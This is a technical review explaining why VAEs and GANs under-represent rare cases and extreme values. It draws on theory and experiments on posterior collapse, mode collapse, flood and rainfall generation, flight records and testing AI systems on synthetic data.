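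Separating a rare case from a common one improves reconstruction but increases the KL penalty. In the example with 0 and 10, reserving 1% of the bell curve for the tens adds an average of 0.056 nats per example to this penalty. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) With s = 1, the reconstruction term improves by 0.5 nats, so a flexible enough encoder would separate the two values.

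The same calculation works for a rare case with any frequency p and any distance d from the common case. For small p, separation pays when d is greater than about

s√(2(1 + ln(1/p))).

The threshold is 3.4 times the decoder's spread at a frequency of 1 in 100 and 4.5 times the spread at 1 in 10,000. In an image, d combines the differences in all pixels. A mattress that changes 1,000 pixels by one spread each puts the image about 32 spreads away from the same scene without it, which exceeds both thresholds. A small warning light that changes 15 pixels by the same amount puts it only 3.9 spreads away, so at 1 in 10,000 the VAE's objective is better if the light is averaged out. On this idealised calculation, rare details are more likely to be lost than rare large objects. But keeping even the mattress improves the objective by only about 0.05 nats per training example, which is a small incentive.

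Less flexible networks keep a rare case only if it differs much more from the rest of the data. Wang and Ziyin (2022) study VAEs whose encoder and decoder are both linear in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*. With the standard KL penalty, such a VAE keeps a direction of variation only if the data's standard deviation along it exceeds the decoder's spread. A case that has frequency p and lies at distance d from the other data, in a direction of its own, adds a standard deviation of about d√p along that direction. A 1-in-10,000 case must then be more than 100 spreads away, rather than 4.5, so the linear VAE loses the mattress case. Practical VAEs are neither linear nor unlimited in capacity, so a developer can't predict from theory alone which rare cases one will keep.

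### Posterior collapse and latent vectors that sampling misses

Wang and Ziyin's result concerns partial posterior collapse, in which the encoder stops using some latent dimensions. In complete posterior collapse, the encoder ignores its input and gives every example the same bell curve. A decoder with a fixed Gaussian spread then does best by outputting the average of the whole training set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that complete collapse happens when the decoder's variance s² exceeds the variance of the data in every direction. They tested this condition on eight-dimensional artificial data with a largest variance of 1. As they raised s² past 1, the KL term fell to zero, so the latent vectors carried no information about the examples.

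Wang and Ziyin show that posterior collapse can occur whether or not the decoder's variance is learnable. They take Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) to suggest that a learnable variance would prevent it. That paper, *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, links collapse to the decoder's noise level and proves that in linear VAEs the training objective adds no bad local optima of its own.

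*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) proposes changing the sampling step instead. As the encoder's output for a latent dimension gets noisier, the benefit to reconstruction can fade faster than the pull of the KL penalty, and the dimension collapses. Demisse's method passes less of this noise to the decoder without changing the KL penalty. On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, the number of collapsed dimensions fell from 16 to 1. More active dimensions should make averaging less severe, but they could all describe common variation, so this result is only indirect evidence about rare cases.

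Posterior collapse does not always remove rare cases. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* points out that a sufficiently expressive decoder can model the data without using the latent vector. Its output can then include every rare case at the right frequency, even though the latent vectors are useless.

A VAE can also keep a rare case in latent vectors that random sampling almost never reaches. Averaged over the training data, the KL penalty is the sum of two quantities:

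I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The first is the mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the examples from their latent vectors. The second measures how far the overall distribution of the encoder's latent vectors is from the bell curve that the developer samples from. Demisse notes that the optimiser can't separate the two, so pressure to match the bell curve also removes information about the examples.

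Suppose a one-in-10,000 case has latent vectors centred on 5 in one dimension, with a spread of 0.1, and the decoder produces the case wherever the value in that dimension exceeds 4.7. A draw from the bell curve exceeds 4.7 about 1.3 times in a million, so the VAE generates the case about 1/77 as often as it really occurs. Placing the case there adds only about 0.0014 nats to the average KL penalty. The decoder may still reconstruct the real examples perfectly, so a developer who checks only reconstructions won't notice the loss.

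Random draws can also land in regions that the encoder never uses. Rezende and Viola call these holes, and the training objective does not constrain what the decoder outputs there. A test suite could therefore contain unrealistic scenes from the holes while lacking real rare cases.

*Generative Models* (2026) advises developers to lower β, the weight on the KL penalty, when reconstructions are poor and to raise it when generated samples are poor. These adjustments conflict if a VAE has both problems. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) also treats blurry reconstruction and blurry generation as separate problems, because lowering the decoder's variance helps with the first but not necessarily the second.

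### Why a GAN can omit a case at little cost

In GAN training, the discriminator tries to raise a shared value and the generator tries to lower it. If real examples have density p(x) and generated ones have density g(x), the best possible discriminator gives x the score p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)). Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey of GAN theory, go through the result of Goodfellow and colleagues that the value then equals 2·JS(p, g) − log 4. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

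JS(p, g) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(g ‖ m),

where m is the equal mixture of p and g. It is zero when the two distributions match and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69 nats, when they have nothing in common.

If a generator omits a one-in-10,000 case and reproduces everything else in the right proportions, the divergence rises from zero to about ½ × 0.0001 × ln 2, or 0.000035 nats, which is one twenty-thousandth of its maximum.

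The discriminator rarely has a chance to detect the omission, because with batches of 256 real scenes, the case appears in only about one batch in forty. Even then, it affects the generator only indirectly, since Goodfellow notes that all the generator's information about the training data comes through the discriminator. The generator's updates depend on how the discriminator rates generated scenes. If none of those scenes looks remotely like a person with a mattress, a high rating for real ones will probably have little effect.

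A discriminator of limited size may not detect even a much larger loss of variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, consider a generator that outputs only m fixed examples, drawn once from the real distribution. If m is at least of order

k log(k/ε) / ε²,

then with high probability no discriminator with k parameters can tell this generator from the real distribution by more than ε. The proof relies on the limited number of essentially different discriminators that k parameters allow. A large enough sample gives nearly the right average score for all of them at once. More real training examples do not help the discriminator, because its capacity is the limiting factor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that a small measured distance can mean either that the distributions are close or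 that the discriminator is too weak to see the difference.

The theorem does not prove that GANs lose rare cases, because a sample of m real examples can include some, and for a large network m may exceed the size of any training set. But it also gives little assurance that GANs keep them. If a discriminator's scores lie between 0 and 1, omitting a one-in-10,000 case changes its average score by at most 0.0001. For the measured distance to be reliable at this level, ε must be 0.0001, and Arora and colleagues' bound would then require at least 1/ε², or 100 million, training examples per discriminator parameter, up to a constant. This is a worst-case bound, but no developer could collect that much data.

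Mode collapse can remove common cases too. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proves that if the discriminator stays fixed, the best generator maps every latent vector to an example that the discriminator rates as most likely to be real, and this can be the same example for every vector. In actual training, the discriminator then learns to reject that example and the generator moves to another.

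Goodfellow explains mode collapse by the order in which the generator and discriminator move. The generator should produce the output that does best against the discriminator's best response, but alternating updates often behave as if the generator moved last. In an experiment on data with several separate clusters, the generator produced one cluster at a time and kept switching between them. Goodfellow says that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common. If the generator is still switching when training ends, the kinds of scene in the test suite depend partly on when the developer stopped.

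### How the objectives treat a missing case

Many generators are trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the real examples as probable as possible under the model. This is the same as minimising KL(p ‖ g), the average of log(p/g) over real examples, where p is the distribution of real data and g is the model's distribution. A VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, while a GAN with an ideal discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Researchers often compare both objectives with the reverse divergence KL(g ‖ p), which averages over generated examples instead.

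The table gives the cost of under-representing a one-in-10,000 case, in ten-thousandths of a nat, when everything else keeps its right proportions.

| Generated frequency of the case | KL(p ‖ g), likelihood | Jensen–Shannon | KL(g ‖ p), reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the real frequency | 1.4 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| One millionth of the real frequency | 12.8 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| Zero | infinite | 0.35 | 1.0 |

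Training by likelihood therefore rules out omitting the case completely, but making it a million times rarer lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.0013 nats. The case would then appear once in 10 billion generated scenes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is nearly the same at that frequency as when the case is absent.

A VAE with a Gaussian decoder gives every possible image some probability, so it never incurs the infinite penalty. It can cover a rare example by moving its average slightly and widening its spread, as in the case with 0 and 10. A GAN's generator can't reduce its loss with a similarly vague approximation, because the discriminator can easily reject blurred images.

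Goodfellow attributes mode collapse to the way GANs are trained, rather than to the choice of divergence. He once thought the divergence explained why VAEs blur and GANs drop cases, and Padala and Gujar report that it is commonly believed to explain why GAN images are sharp. Goodfellow gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, GANs trained to minimise KL(p ‖ g) still produce sharp images and still concentrate on a few kinds. Second, GANs often produce fewer kinds than their networks could represent, whereas even the reverse divergence favours as many as the network can represent. The table can still explain why training does so little to correct the loss of a rare case.

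Someone inspecting a test suite can spot a VAE's blurred scenes more easily than a GAN's mode collapse, because a GAN's scenes can all look right even if an entire kind of scene is missing. Blurred scenes may also make the system under test fail for reasons unrelated to the road.

### What the remedies repair

One remedy for mode collapse is to give the discriminator several samples at once. In minibatch features, the version Goodfellow describes, the discriminator measures how close each example is to a batch of generated scenes and to a batch of real ones. It can then detect when a generator's outputs are too similar to each other, even if each one looks real.

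Judging scenes in packs helps much less with rare cases. If the discriminator judges packs of ten scenes, about one real pack in 1,000 contains the one-in-10,000 case. Omitting the case therefore produces ten times as much Jensen–Shannon divergence per pack as it would per single scene, or about 0.00035 nats. But each pack also uses ten times as many scenes, so the signal per scene is no stronger. Almost every batch from a suite without the case would still have plenty of variety.

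Other methods change how the two networks train against each other. Unrolled GANs compute the generator's update as if the discriminator had already taken several more training steps, which makes the generator less likely to exploit a temporary weakness in the discriminator. Goodfellow reports that ten steps or fewer can noticeably reduce the loss of clusters, but the method had not yet been scaled to large image collections. Arora and colleagues train several generators and discriminators together. On small photographs, a mixture of five raised a standard score of image quality and variety from 7.16 to 7.72, while a single GAN of about the same total size reached 7.34. However, this score could improve even if the generators produced no additional rare cases.

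Conditional generation gives the generator a label as well as a latent vector. If the footage has labels for people carrying large objects, the carmaker can show these scenes more often in training and request any number of them afterwards. This corrects the frequency of a known, labelled case and makes it common enough in training for the discriminator to learn it. Conditional generation cannot supply a kind of case that nobody has labelled, and the generator may still produce little variety within a label, so a thousand requested mattress scenes might show the same few mattresses. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found near-duplicate images within single classes of a label-conditioned GAN.

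The corresponding remedy for VAEs is a decoder with a better likelihood. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (2020) recommends learning the decoder's variance from the data. For images that a VAE can reconstruct closely, this lowers the variance, so training puts more weight on preserving differences between examples. But in a region that already mixes 0 and 10, the best Gaussian still has a mean of 0.1 and a spread of about 1. A Gaussian has only one peak, so no choice of variance will make it output mostly zeros and occasional tens.

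An autoregressive decoder can avoid this averaging because it generates an image pixel by pixel, with each pixel's distribution depending on the pixels before it. It can give a pixel value of 0 a probability of 99% and a value of 10 a probability of 1%, sample one of them, and keep the following pixels consistent with it. *Image Generation Models* describes PixelVAE, in which the latent vector handles the overall content and an autoregressive decoder handles local detail. However, strong decoders are especially prone to ignoring the latent vector, and they still learn from likelihood, which barely penalises giving a rare case too little probability.

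### Retraining on generated data

Developers sometimes train a new generator on the output of an old one, deliberately or because generated images have ended up in the training data. The loss of rare cases can then accumulate over successive generators, an effect called model collapse. This can happen even if every generator perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its own training set.

Suppose each training set contains 10,000 scenes and mattresses appear in 1 in 10,000 real scenes. The first set, drawn from real footage, has a 37% chance of containing no mattress. If each later set comes entirely from the previous generator, mattresses cannot return once they are missing from a set. The chance that they are missing rises to 53% by the second set, 73% by the fifth and 84% by the tenth.

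A generator that under-represents the case makes the decline faster. If each one halves the frequency that it finds in its training set, the fifth generator produces a mattress once in 320,000 scenes. Keeping real data in every training set prevents the frequency from falling to zero. Let r be the share of real data, p the frequency of the case in it, and a the fraction of the training frequency that each generator reproduces. The generated frequency f then changes from one generator to the next according to

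f_new = a(rp + (1 − r)f_old),

and settles at arp / (1 − a(1 − r)). With a at one half and real data making up half of each training set, it settles at a third of the real frequency. If real data make up only a tenth, it settles at an eleventh. More real data therefore reduce the loss, but even a training set with nothing else leaves the frequency at half its true value, because each generator still halves it. And if the original footage contained no mattress, p is zero and keeping that footage makes no difference.

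## Controlled experiments on what generators leave out

To measure what a generator leaves out of the tail, researchers need far more real data than they train it on, because the rarest events may not occur in the training data. In experiments on extreme values, they therefore train on a small part of a dataset and compare the generator's output with the rest. Rare kinds of example are harder to measure than extreme values because nobody has a complete list of the kinds that exist. Researchers have instead counted distinct outputs, compared the objects in real and generated images, or added a rare attribute to the data. None of these experiments used generated data to test an AI system, so they can show that some inputs are missing, but not whether a failure went undetected as a result.

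### Two measures that can disagree

Huster and colleagues tested their Pareto GAN on four heavy-tailed datasets: the times between 136 million keystrokes, daily views of Wikipedia articles, numbers of connections in the LiveJournal social network, and daily percentage changes in the prices of S&P 500 stocks. They used less than 10% of each dataset for training and less than 10% for validation, and kept the rest for testing so that the test set could contain values more extreme than any in training. For comparison, they trained GANs with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and Gaussian noise with an exponentiated output (the lognormal design). All of them had four layers of only 32 units.

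They scored each generator in two ways. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of real values up to x, G(x) is the share of generated values up to x, and the maximum is over all levels x. A KS of 0.02 means that the two shares never differ by more than 2 percentage points. A generator that omits the top 1% of values therefore adds a gap of only 0.01, however large the omitted values are.

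The log-log area compares the sizes of values that have the same rank. If r₁ is the largest of n real values, r₂ the second largest and so on, and g₁, g₂ and so on are the corresponding generated values, the area is

Σ |ln rᵢ − ln gᵢ| · ln((i + 1)/i).

This is roughly the area between the two curves on a log-log graph of how often the data exceed each level. Each tenfold step in rarity has the same total weight, so the 100 largest of a million values carry a third of the weight. If every generated value were half the real value of the same rank, the area for a million values would be 9.6.

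The flood example shows how differently the two measures respond to errors in the tail. The generator with the exponential tail produced 0.07 flows above 100 where the real data contained 10. If it matched the real flows perfectly below the 99% point, its KS would be 0.0014, which is less than the typical chance difference between two samples of 100,000 real flows. The generator's log-log area on 100,000 flows would be about 3.5, and over 90% of it would come from the 100 largest values.

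The results on two of the real datasets show the same contrast.

| Generator | Area, keystrokes | Area, Wikipedia | KS, keystrokes | KS, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto noise | 21.1 | 4.5 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| Lognormal | 41.0 | 9.5 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Gaussian noise | 59.5 | 8.6 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| Uniform noise | 67.8 | 10.3 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

On the keystroke data, replacing Gaussian noise with Pareto noise cut the area from 59.5 to 21.1, but KS only fell from 0.020 to 0.013. On the Wikipedia data, the lognormal GAN had a better KS than the Gaussian GAN but a worse area. The Pareto GAN also had the smallest area on the LiveJournal and S&P 500 data.

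The small networks in the table probably exaggerate the Pareto GAN's advantage. When Huster and colleagues varied the number of units per layer on the keystroke data, the Pareto GAN stayed accurate in the tail down to 32 units, whereas the other GANs became much worse as their networks shrank. A bigger Gaussian GAN might therefore do better in the tail than the table suggests.

Huster and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with 1,000 measured quantities that depended on only 100 hidden ones. The tail indexes ranged from 0.5 to 3, which means the tails were extremely heavy. They trained each generator on 10,000 examples, then compared a million generated examples with a million real ones. The average area was 132 for Gaussian noise, 216 for the lognormal design and 28 for the Pareto GAN. With natural logarithms, an area of 28 still means generated values typically differ from real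 ones of the same rank by a factor of about eight.

Pareto noise alone did not produce this improvement. Huster and colleagues also trained with Pareto noise and an ordinary distance measure, which is infinite for such heavy tails. The area was then 197, worse than with Gaussian noise, and many of the generated quantities had a long tail in one direction but were bounded in the other. Changing the noise without changing the training objective could therefore make the tail worse.

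### Floods and storms beyond the training data

Lafon and colleagues tested whether a generator can produce floods unlike any in its training data. They used 50 years of daily flows from five stations in the upper Danube basin, training on one day in every 25 (730 days) and keeping the other 17,486 as a test set. They counted the days on which several stations at once exceeded their 99% level, the flow each station exceeds on 1% of test days. No training day met this condition, even for the first three stations. Each trained generator produced as many days as the test set contained.

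| Stations above their 99% level on the same day | Real test days | Standard VAE | Pareto GAN | Extreme-value VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 0.48% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| First four | 0.40% | 0% | 0.13% | 0.20% |
| All five | 0.25% | 0% | 0.09% | 0.18% |

The standard VAE produced no five-station floods, although the test data contained about 44 such days. The extreme-value VAE, which generates the total flow and each station's share of it separately, produced them at 46% to 72% of their real frequency. A flood-warning developer using it would get a usable number of these floods, but would underestimate how often they occur if they relied on the generated counts.

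The lack of training examples explains only part of the standard VAE's failure. All five stations exceeded the lower 90% level together on 3.8% of training days (about 28 days) and 5.1% of test days. The standard VAE generated these joint floods only 2.5% of the time, about a third less often than they occurred in its training data.

The Pareto GAN's figures for three and four stations are identical. When Lafon and colleagues repeated the experiment, the two proportions always matched at the 90% level and above. They attribute this to the tendency of such networks to put extreme outputs along a few fixed directions. If a warning system fails when three stations are very high and the fourth is not, this GAN's output would not reveal the failure, because it would never include that situation.

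High water lasts for days, so the 44 test days probably come from far fewer floods, and the percentages are less certain than one would expect from 17,486 days of data. The training set also happened to contain fewer three-station floods than the average of about 3.5 for 730 random days. Lafon and colleagues tuned the Pareto GAN themselves and acknowledge that their version may not be the best possible.

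They also tested the models on artificial data with a known tail. With 250 training examples and a tail index of 2/3, the standard VAE's loss on the overall size of events rose from 1.21 on the training data to infinity on the test data, meaning it gave some of the largest values effectively no probability. The extreme-value VAE, which estimated the tail index itself, had a loss of 0.95 on the training data and 1.15 on the test data.

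In *ExGAN*, Bhatia, Jain and Hooi (2021) measured how long a generator takes to produce extreme examples. They trained a DCGAN, an early image GAN, on maps of daily rainfall in the United States from 2010 to 2016. They then generated maps until 100 had a total rainfall within 10% of a chosen level. For the level that real rainfall exceeds on 1% of days, this took 7.6 seconds. For the 0.1% level, the DCGAN produced no matching maps in an hour. At a tenth of its rate for the 1% level, it would have produced about 4,800.

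However, the 0.1% level is uncertain because Bhatia and colleagues calculated it from a fitted generalized Pareto distribution, and seven years contain only two or three days that rare. If they set the level too high, the real shortfall is smaller.

ExGAN makes its training data more extreme in steps. Each round drops the least extreme quarter of the remaining real rainfall maps, replaces them with the most extreme generated maps, and retrains the GAN. A final GAN takes the desired amount of rainfall as an input, and it produced 100 maps in 0.002 seconds at every level tested. After ten rounds, though, only about 6% of the training maps were real. A city could use ExGAN to test its flood defences against very heavy rain, but it would have few real storms to compare with the generated maps to check that the rain falls in realistic places.

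### Extreme flights and impossible ones

River flows and rainfall are purely numerical, but many AI systems take records that mix numbers with categories. *TailBooster* (Aly, Sharpanskykh and Hoekstra, 2026) used 60,767 records of flights to and from New York State in January 2023. Its base generator was a TVAE, a version of the VAE for tables, and the aim was to generate better synthetic records of very long flights and very late arrivals.

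They defined extremes using a common rule for outliers. The rule takes the range that contains the middle half of the values, extends it on each side by one and a half times its width, and counts anything outside as extreme. The extremes were flights with more than 282 minutes in the air and arrivals more than 58.5 minutes late or more than 65.5 minutes early. 6.1% of flights had an extreme air time and 9.0% had an extreme arrival time, so these extremes are far more common than a one-in-10,000 failure.

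A TVAE trained on all the records produced extreme air times at 71% of their real frequency and extreme arrival times at 91%. The shortfall was larger for the longest delays, which ran to several hundred minutes in the real data but stayed well below that in the generated data.

TailBooster trains an additional TVAE on each group of extreme records, so that ordinary flights no longer dominate the training objective. Aly and colleagues then filter the output and merge it with ordinary synthetic records. In the merged data, 9.2% of flights had an extreme air time and 14.5% had an extreme arrival time. Both proportions are higher than in the real data, which helps a developer looking for failures, but failure rates estimated from such data would need reweighting.

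To see how realistic the extremes were, Aly and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. On extreme air times, the classifier reached 89% with the plain TVAE's records and 62% with TailBooster's; on extreme arrival times, 88% and 65%. But it also reached 88% on the plain TVAE's records as a whole, so this test doesn't show that the plain generator's extremes were less realistic than its ordinary flights.

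Some synthetic flights were impossible, such as a long route with a very short time in the air. A system's failure on such a flight may not matter in use. TailBooster removes impossible records in two steps. It first rejects any flight between two airports that have no direct flight in the historical data. It then passes the airports, the distance and the air time through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs unusual combinations badly because it was trained only on real flights, so TailBooster discards any record whose reconstruction error exceeds that of 99% of real records. This second step removed 3,091 of the plain TVAE's 62,803 records.

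The same filter would discard 1% of the real flights it learned from, probably including some of the strangest. This matters little for training data, but it could weaken a test suite. An emergency can force an unusual flight path, which might be exactly what a tester needs, but the filter could remove it as an error. The autoencoder also gets no data on delays, so it cannot detect an implausible one.

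Aly and colleagues came closest to connecting the extremes that generators leave out with the behaviour of an AI system. They trained six kinds of prediction model on the extreme records from each dataset and tested them on real extreme flights. The table gives the range of the six models' average errors, in minutes.

| Training data | Error on extreme air times | Error on extreme arrival times |
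|---|---|---|
| Plain TVAE | 19.4–23.6 | 34.4–47.6 |
| TailBooster | 10.2–12.2 | 14.9–34.0 |
| Real records | 6.3–9.9 | 11.5–32.9 |

TailBooster roughly halved the error on air times, though training on real records still gave better predictions. One model trained on the plain TVAE's records predicted almost the same delay for every badly delayed flight, so those records carried little information about how severe a delay would be. The experiment used generated flights for training and real flights for testing, so it does not measure which errors a generated test set would have missed.

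Aly and colleagues also report that models predicted better when trained on real records plus synthetic extremes than on real records alone. With a random forest, for example, the error on air times fell from 6.34 to 2.57 minutes. This comparison may not be fair, because they describe splitting only the real dataset into training and test parts and using every other dataset entirely for training. The combined dataset contains all the real records, so unless they removed the test flights from it, the models trained on it were tested on flights already in their training data.

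### Counting a GAN's distinct outputs

In 2017, Arora and Zhang used the "birthday paradox" to estimate how many different images a GAN can produce. Duplicates become likely when the number of draws reaches about the square root of the number of equally likely outcomes. With 365 possible birthdays, for example, a group of 23 people has about an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

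Their test draws a batch of s generated images, uses a computer to find the 20 most similar pairs, and has a person check whether any of them show essentially the same picture. If batches of size s contain a duplicate at least half the time, the GAN probably has no more than about s² distinct images. The reasoning rests on a simple bound. If some set of N images has a total probability of ρ, then M draws contain a duplicate with probability at least

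1 − exp(−M²ρ / (2N)).

Arora and Zhang trained GANs on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a DCGAN, batches of about 400 generated faces were enough to contain duplicates, which suggests it could produce at most 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than in the training set. ALI, another GAN design, needed batches of about 1,000, which suggests a million distinct faces. Padala and Gujar give estimates of 640,000 and 1 million from a later version of the study, so 160,000 may be too low. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so the DCGAN was not just copying a small part of its data.

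In another experiment, the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. This agrees with the theorem that a discriminator of limited size cannot detect a limited variety of outputs. Arora and Zhang call the experiment a crude first test because they changed only the number of channels in the discriminator's layers.

Variety also differed greatly between kinds of image. With a GAN that takes a label as input, finding duplicates took batches of 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships, but only 50 for cars or frogs. The car result implies about 2,500 distinct car images, compared with 6,000 real ones in the dataset. A carmaker who requested 10,000 car images from this generator would get at most a few thousand different tests, and the usual bound on the failure rate would be too optimistic.

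The number of distinct outputs is weak evidence of whether a given rare case, such as a mattress in the street, is among them. A generator with 160,000 equally likely street scenes could have 16 that show a one-in-10,000 case, which is the right share, while another could produce billions of different scenes and never show a mattress. The estimate of distinct outputs also falls if a few outputs are very common. If one image had a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 would usually contain it at least twice, even if the other 90% were spread over a huge number of images.

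Arora and Zhang could not determine whether VAEs produce more or less variety than GANs. The VAE-generated faces were so blurry that a person could not tell whether two of them showed the same face.

### Objects missing from generated rooms and churches

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked directly for objects that GANs leave out. They used a segmentation network to assign each pixel of 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images to one of 336 classes, such as bed, person or fence, and compared how many pixels each class covered in the two sets. To see how much of the difference came from chance, they also compared two random sets of real images, which differed only slightly.

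A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms produced too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps, among other things. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes people and fences as systematically absent from such images. This claim is slightly stronger than the pixel counts support, since they show only that there were too few of them overall.

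An object could be missing from the counts because the GAN draws it so badly that the segmentation network fails to recognise it. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs containing such objects and searched for the closest image that the GAN's later layers could produce. They searched only the later layers because reconstructing an image through the whole network was too difficult. These layers can produce every image the whole generator can, so if they can't produce an object, neither can the generator. In the closest images, large human figures had disappeared and the scene continued where they had been.

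This supports the idea that a GAN's images can look convincing while a kind of object is missing. It doesn't quite prove this for any single photograph, because the search might have missed a better match. But the method reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, which makes a failed search less likely.

The size of the problem depended strongly on the GAN. Bau and colleagues combined the differences in the averages and correlations of the pixel counts into a single distance. On bedroom images, this distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, the newest of the three. StyleGAN got the amount of bed, curtain and cushion about right but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

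None of these objects is as rare as the mattress on the crossing. Bau and colleagues concentrated on the most common classes because most classes are absent from most images. In a sample of 10,000 real images, a one-in-10,000 object appears once on average, so its absence from the generated sample would not prove that the GAN leaves it out. The improvement from WGAN-GP to StyleGAN therefore shows that newer GANs leave out fewer common objects, but not how much they improved on rare ones.

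### Rare attributes in new combinations

A test set may also need to combine a rare attribute with a condition it never appeared with in the training data. If everyone carrying a mattress in the carmaker's footage appears in daylight, can the generator produce a person carrying one at night?

*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025), a study from the University of Edinburgh, tested this kind of transfer in VAEs, GANs and diffusion models. In one experiment, the researchers made two coloured versions of a dataset of 60,000 handwritten digits. In the balanced version, half of the images of each digit were green and half red. In the skewed version, every 1 was green and all other digits were red. They trained one generator of the same type on each version and produced 1,000 images with each generator. Two classifiers then identified the digit and colour of every generated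 image.

For each digit, the researchers compared the share of green images from the two generators with the statistic

z = (P_skewed − P_balanced) / √(P_balanced(1 − P_balanced) / M),

where M is 1,000. If the difference was statistically significant and followed the skew in the training data, they said that the generator had "memorized" the attribute. If it was not significant, they said that the generator had learned it.

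After training on the skewed data, 87% of the GAN's 1s were green, compared with 35% after training on the balanced data. Only about 1% of its other digits were green, so it had not carried the colour over to them. The researchers repeated the experiment with digits that were broken, swollen, thinner or thicker than usual, and with the colours of two makes of car. The diffusion models "memorized" the attribute in every digit experiment. The VAEs tended to do so less than the GANs and diffusion models.

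Green appeared on only one digit in the skewed training images, but it was not rare overall, since about a tenth of the images were green. These results are therefore not evidence that generators lose rare cases. A generator that reproduced the training data perfectly would make every 1 green and no other digit green, and it would be classified in the study as having memorized the colour. The observed rates of 87% and 1% are fairly close to that. The researchers say they were not testing whether generators reproduce the training distribution.

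The statistical test also makes it too easy for a result to count as memorization. It uses M = 1,000 for each digit, although only about 100 of the 1,000 images show any one digit. As a result, a difference of 3 percentage points from a balanced share of 50% is significant, when with 100 images it would have to be about 10 points. The GAN's result for the digit 1 is large enough to remain significant, but some of the smaller effects might not.

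The study's remedy for GANs was spectral decoupling, which penalises the discriminator for giving very high or very low scores. The researchers applied it during the first 80 of 200 rounds of training. It generally reduced the differences on the digits, but in the car experiment it led to successful transfer in only one case.

Transfer would help a carmaker find failures, since it could generate images of someone carrying a mattress at night from daylight examples. It would not generate them at the right frequency, because the footage contains no information about how often people carry mattresses at night. It could also generate combinations that never occur in reality.

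*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses "memorize" in its more usual sense, to reproduce training data. In experiments on artificial data built from hierarchical rules, diffusion models first learned the rules and produced valid new examples. With further training, they began to reproduce parts of training examples and then whole ones, and they memorized frequent examples and features sooner than rare ones. A developer therefore can't count on a diffusion model to preserve a rare scene by copying it. This result does not show how often a rare scene would appear in a generated test set, because examples that are memorized more slowly are not necessarily generated less often.

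The Edinburgh researchers deliberately used simple generators, and *Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* leaves larger designs such as StyleGAN2 and latent diffusion models to future work. Those larger models have been trained on far more varied images than coloured digits, and their training data might already include both mattresses and night scenes in many other combinations.

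## Studies that tested AI systems on generated data

A generated test set can sometimes measure an AI system's accuracy better than the real data used to train the generator, even though VAEs and GANs tend to lose rare cases. The strongest evidence is *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a method called 3S Testing.

### Accuracy in small groups

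When a minority group makes up 1% of a 2,100-record test set, a developer has only 21 records for estimating the system's accuracy in that group. If the true accuracy is 85%, the estimate will be off by about 6 percentage points on average through chance alone.

3S Testing trains a generator on the whole test set, produces many new records for the small group, and measures accuracy on those. The generator is CTGAN, a conditional GAN for tables. Its training data includes only the same 21 real records from the group, so it adds no new information. But it can learn most relationships, such as the one between education and income, from all 2,100 records, and uses the 21 only to learn how the group differs from the rest. This makes the accuracy estimate less dependent on chance. The estimate will be biased, though, if the generator wrongly applies a pattern from the majority to the small group.

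Van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial datasets and on Adult, a set of US census records. On Adult, they trained models to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, estimated each model's accuracy from 2,100 test records, and compared the estimates with its accuracy on another 19,600 real records. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the estimates were off by an average of 11.90 points with generated data and 20.29 points with the real test set alone.

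These errors are surprisingly large. The comparison left out intersections with fewer than 100 records, and an accuracy estimate from 100 random records is off by at most about 4 points on average due to chance. A shortage of data therefore can't explain most of the 20.29 points, and it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from fixing that shortage.

In another experiment, which gave clearer results, they trained CTGAN on the same 8,400 records they had used to train the prediction models. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for one kind of model (gradient-boosted trees) in the five race groups of the Adult data.

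| Group's share of the data | Generated records | Generated and real records | Real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 7.37 | 3.25 | 1.19 |
| 9% | 3.44 | 3.37 | 2.56 |
| 3% | 2.60 | 2.46 | 4.53 |
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 6.51 |
| 1% | 2.23 | 2.15 | 7.73 |

Estimates made with real records had larger errors for smaller groups, roughly as expected from chance. Generated records made the estimate much worse for the largest group, which had plenty of real data, and much better for the smallest two. Across seven kinds of prediction model, generated records gave the better estimate in 11 of 14 comparisons for the 1% groups.

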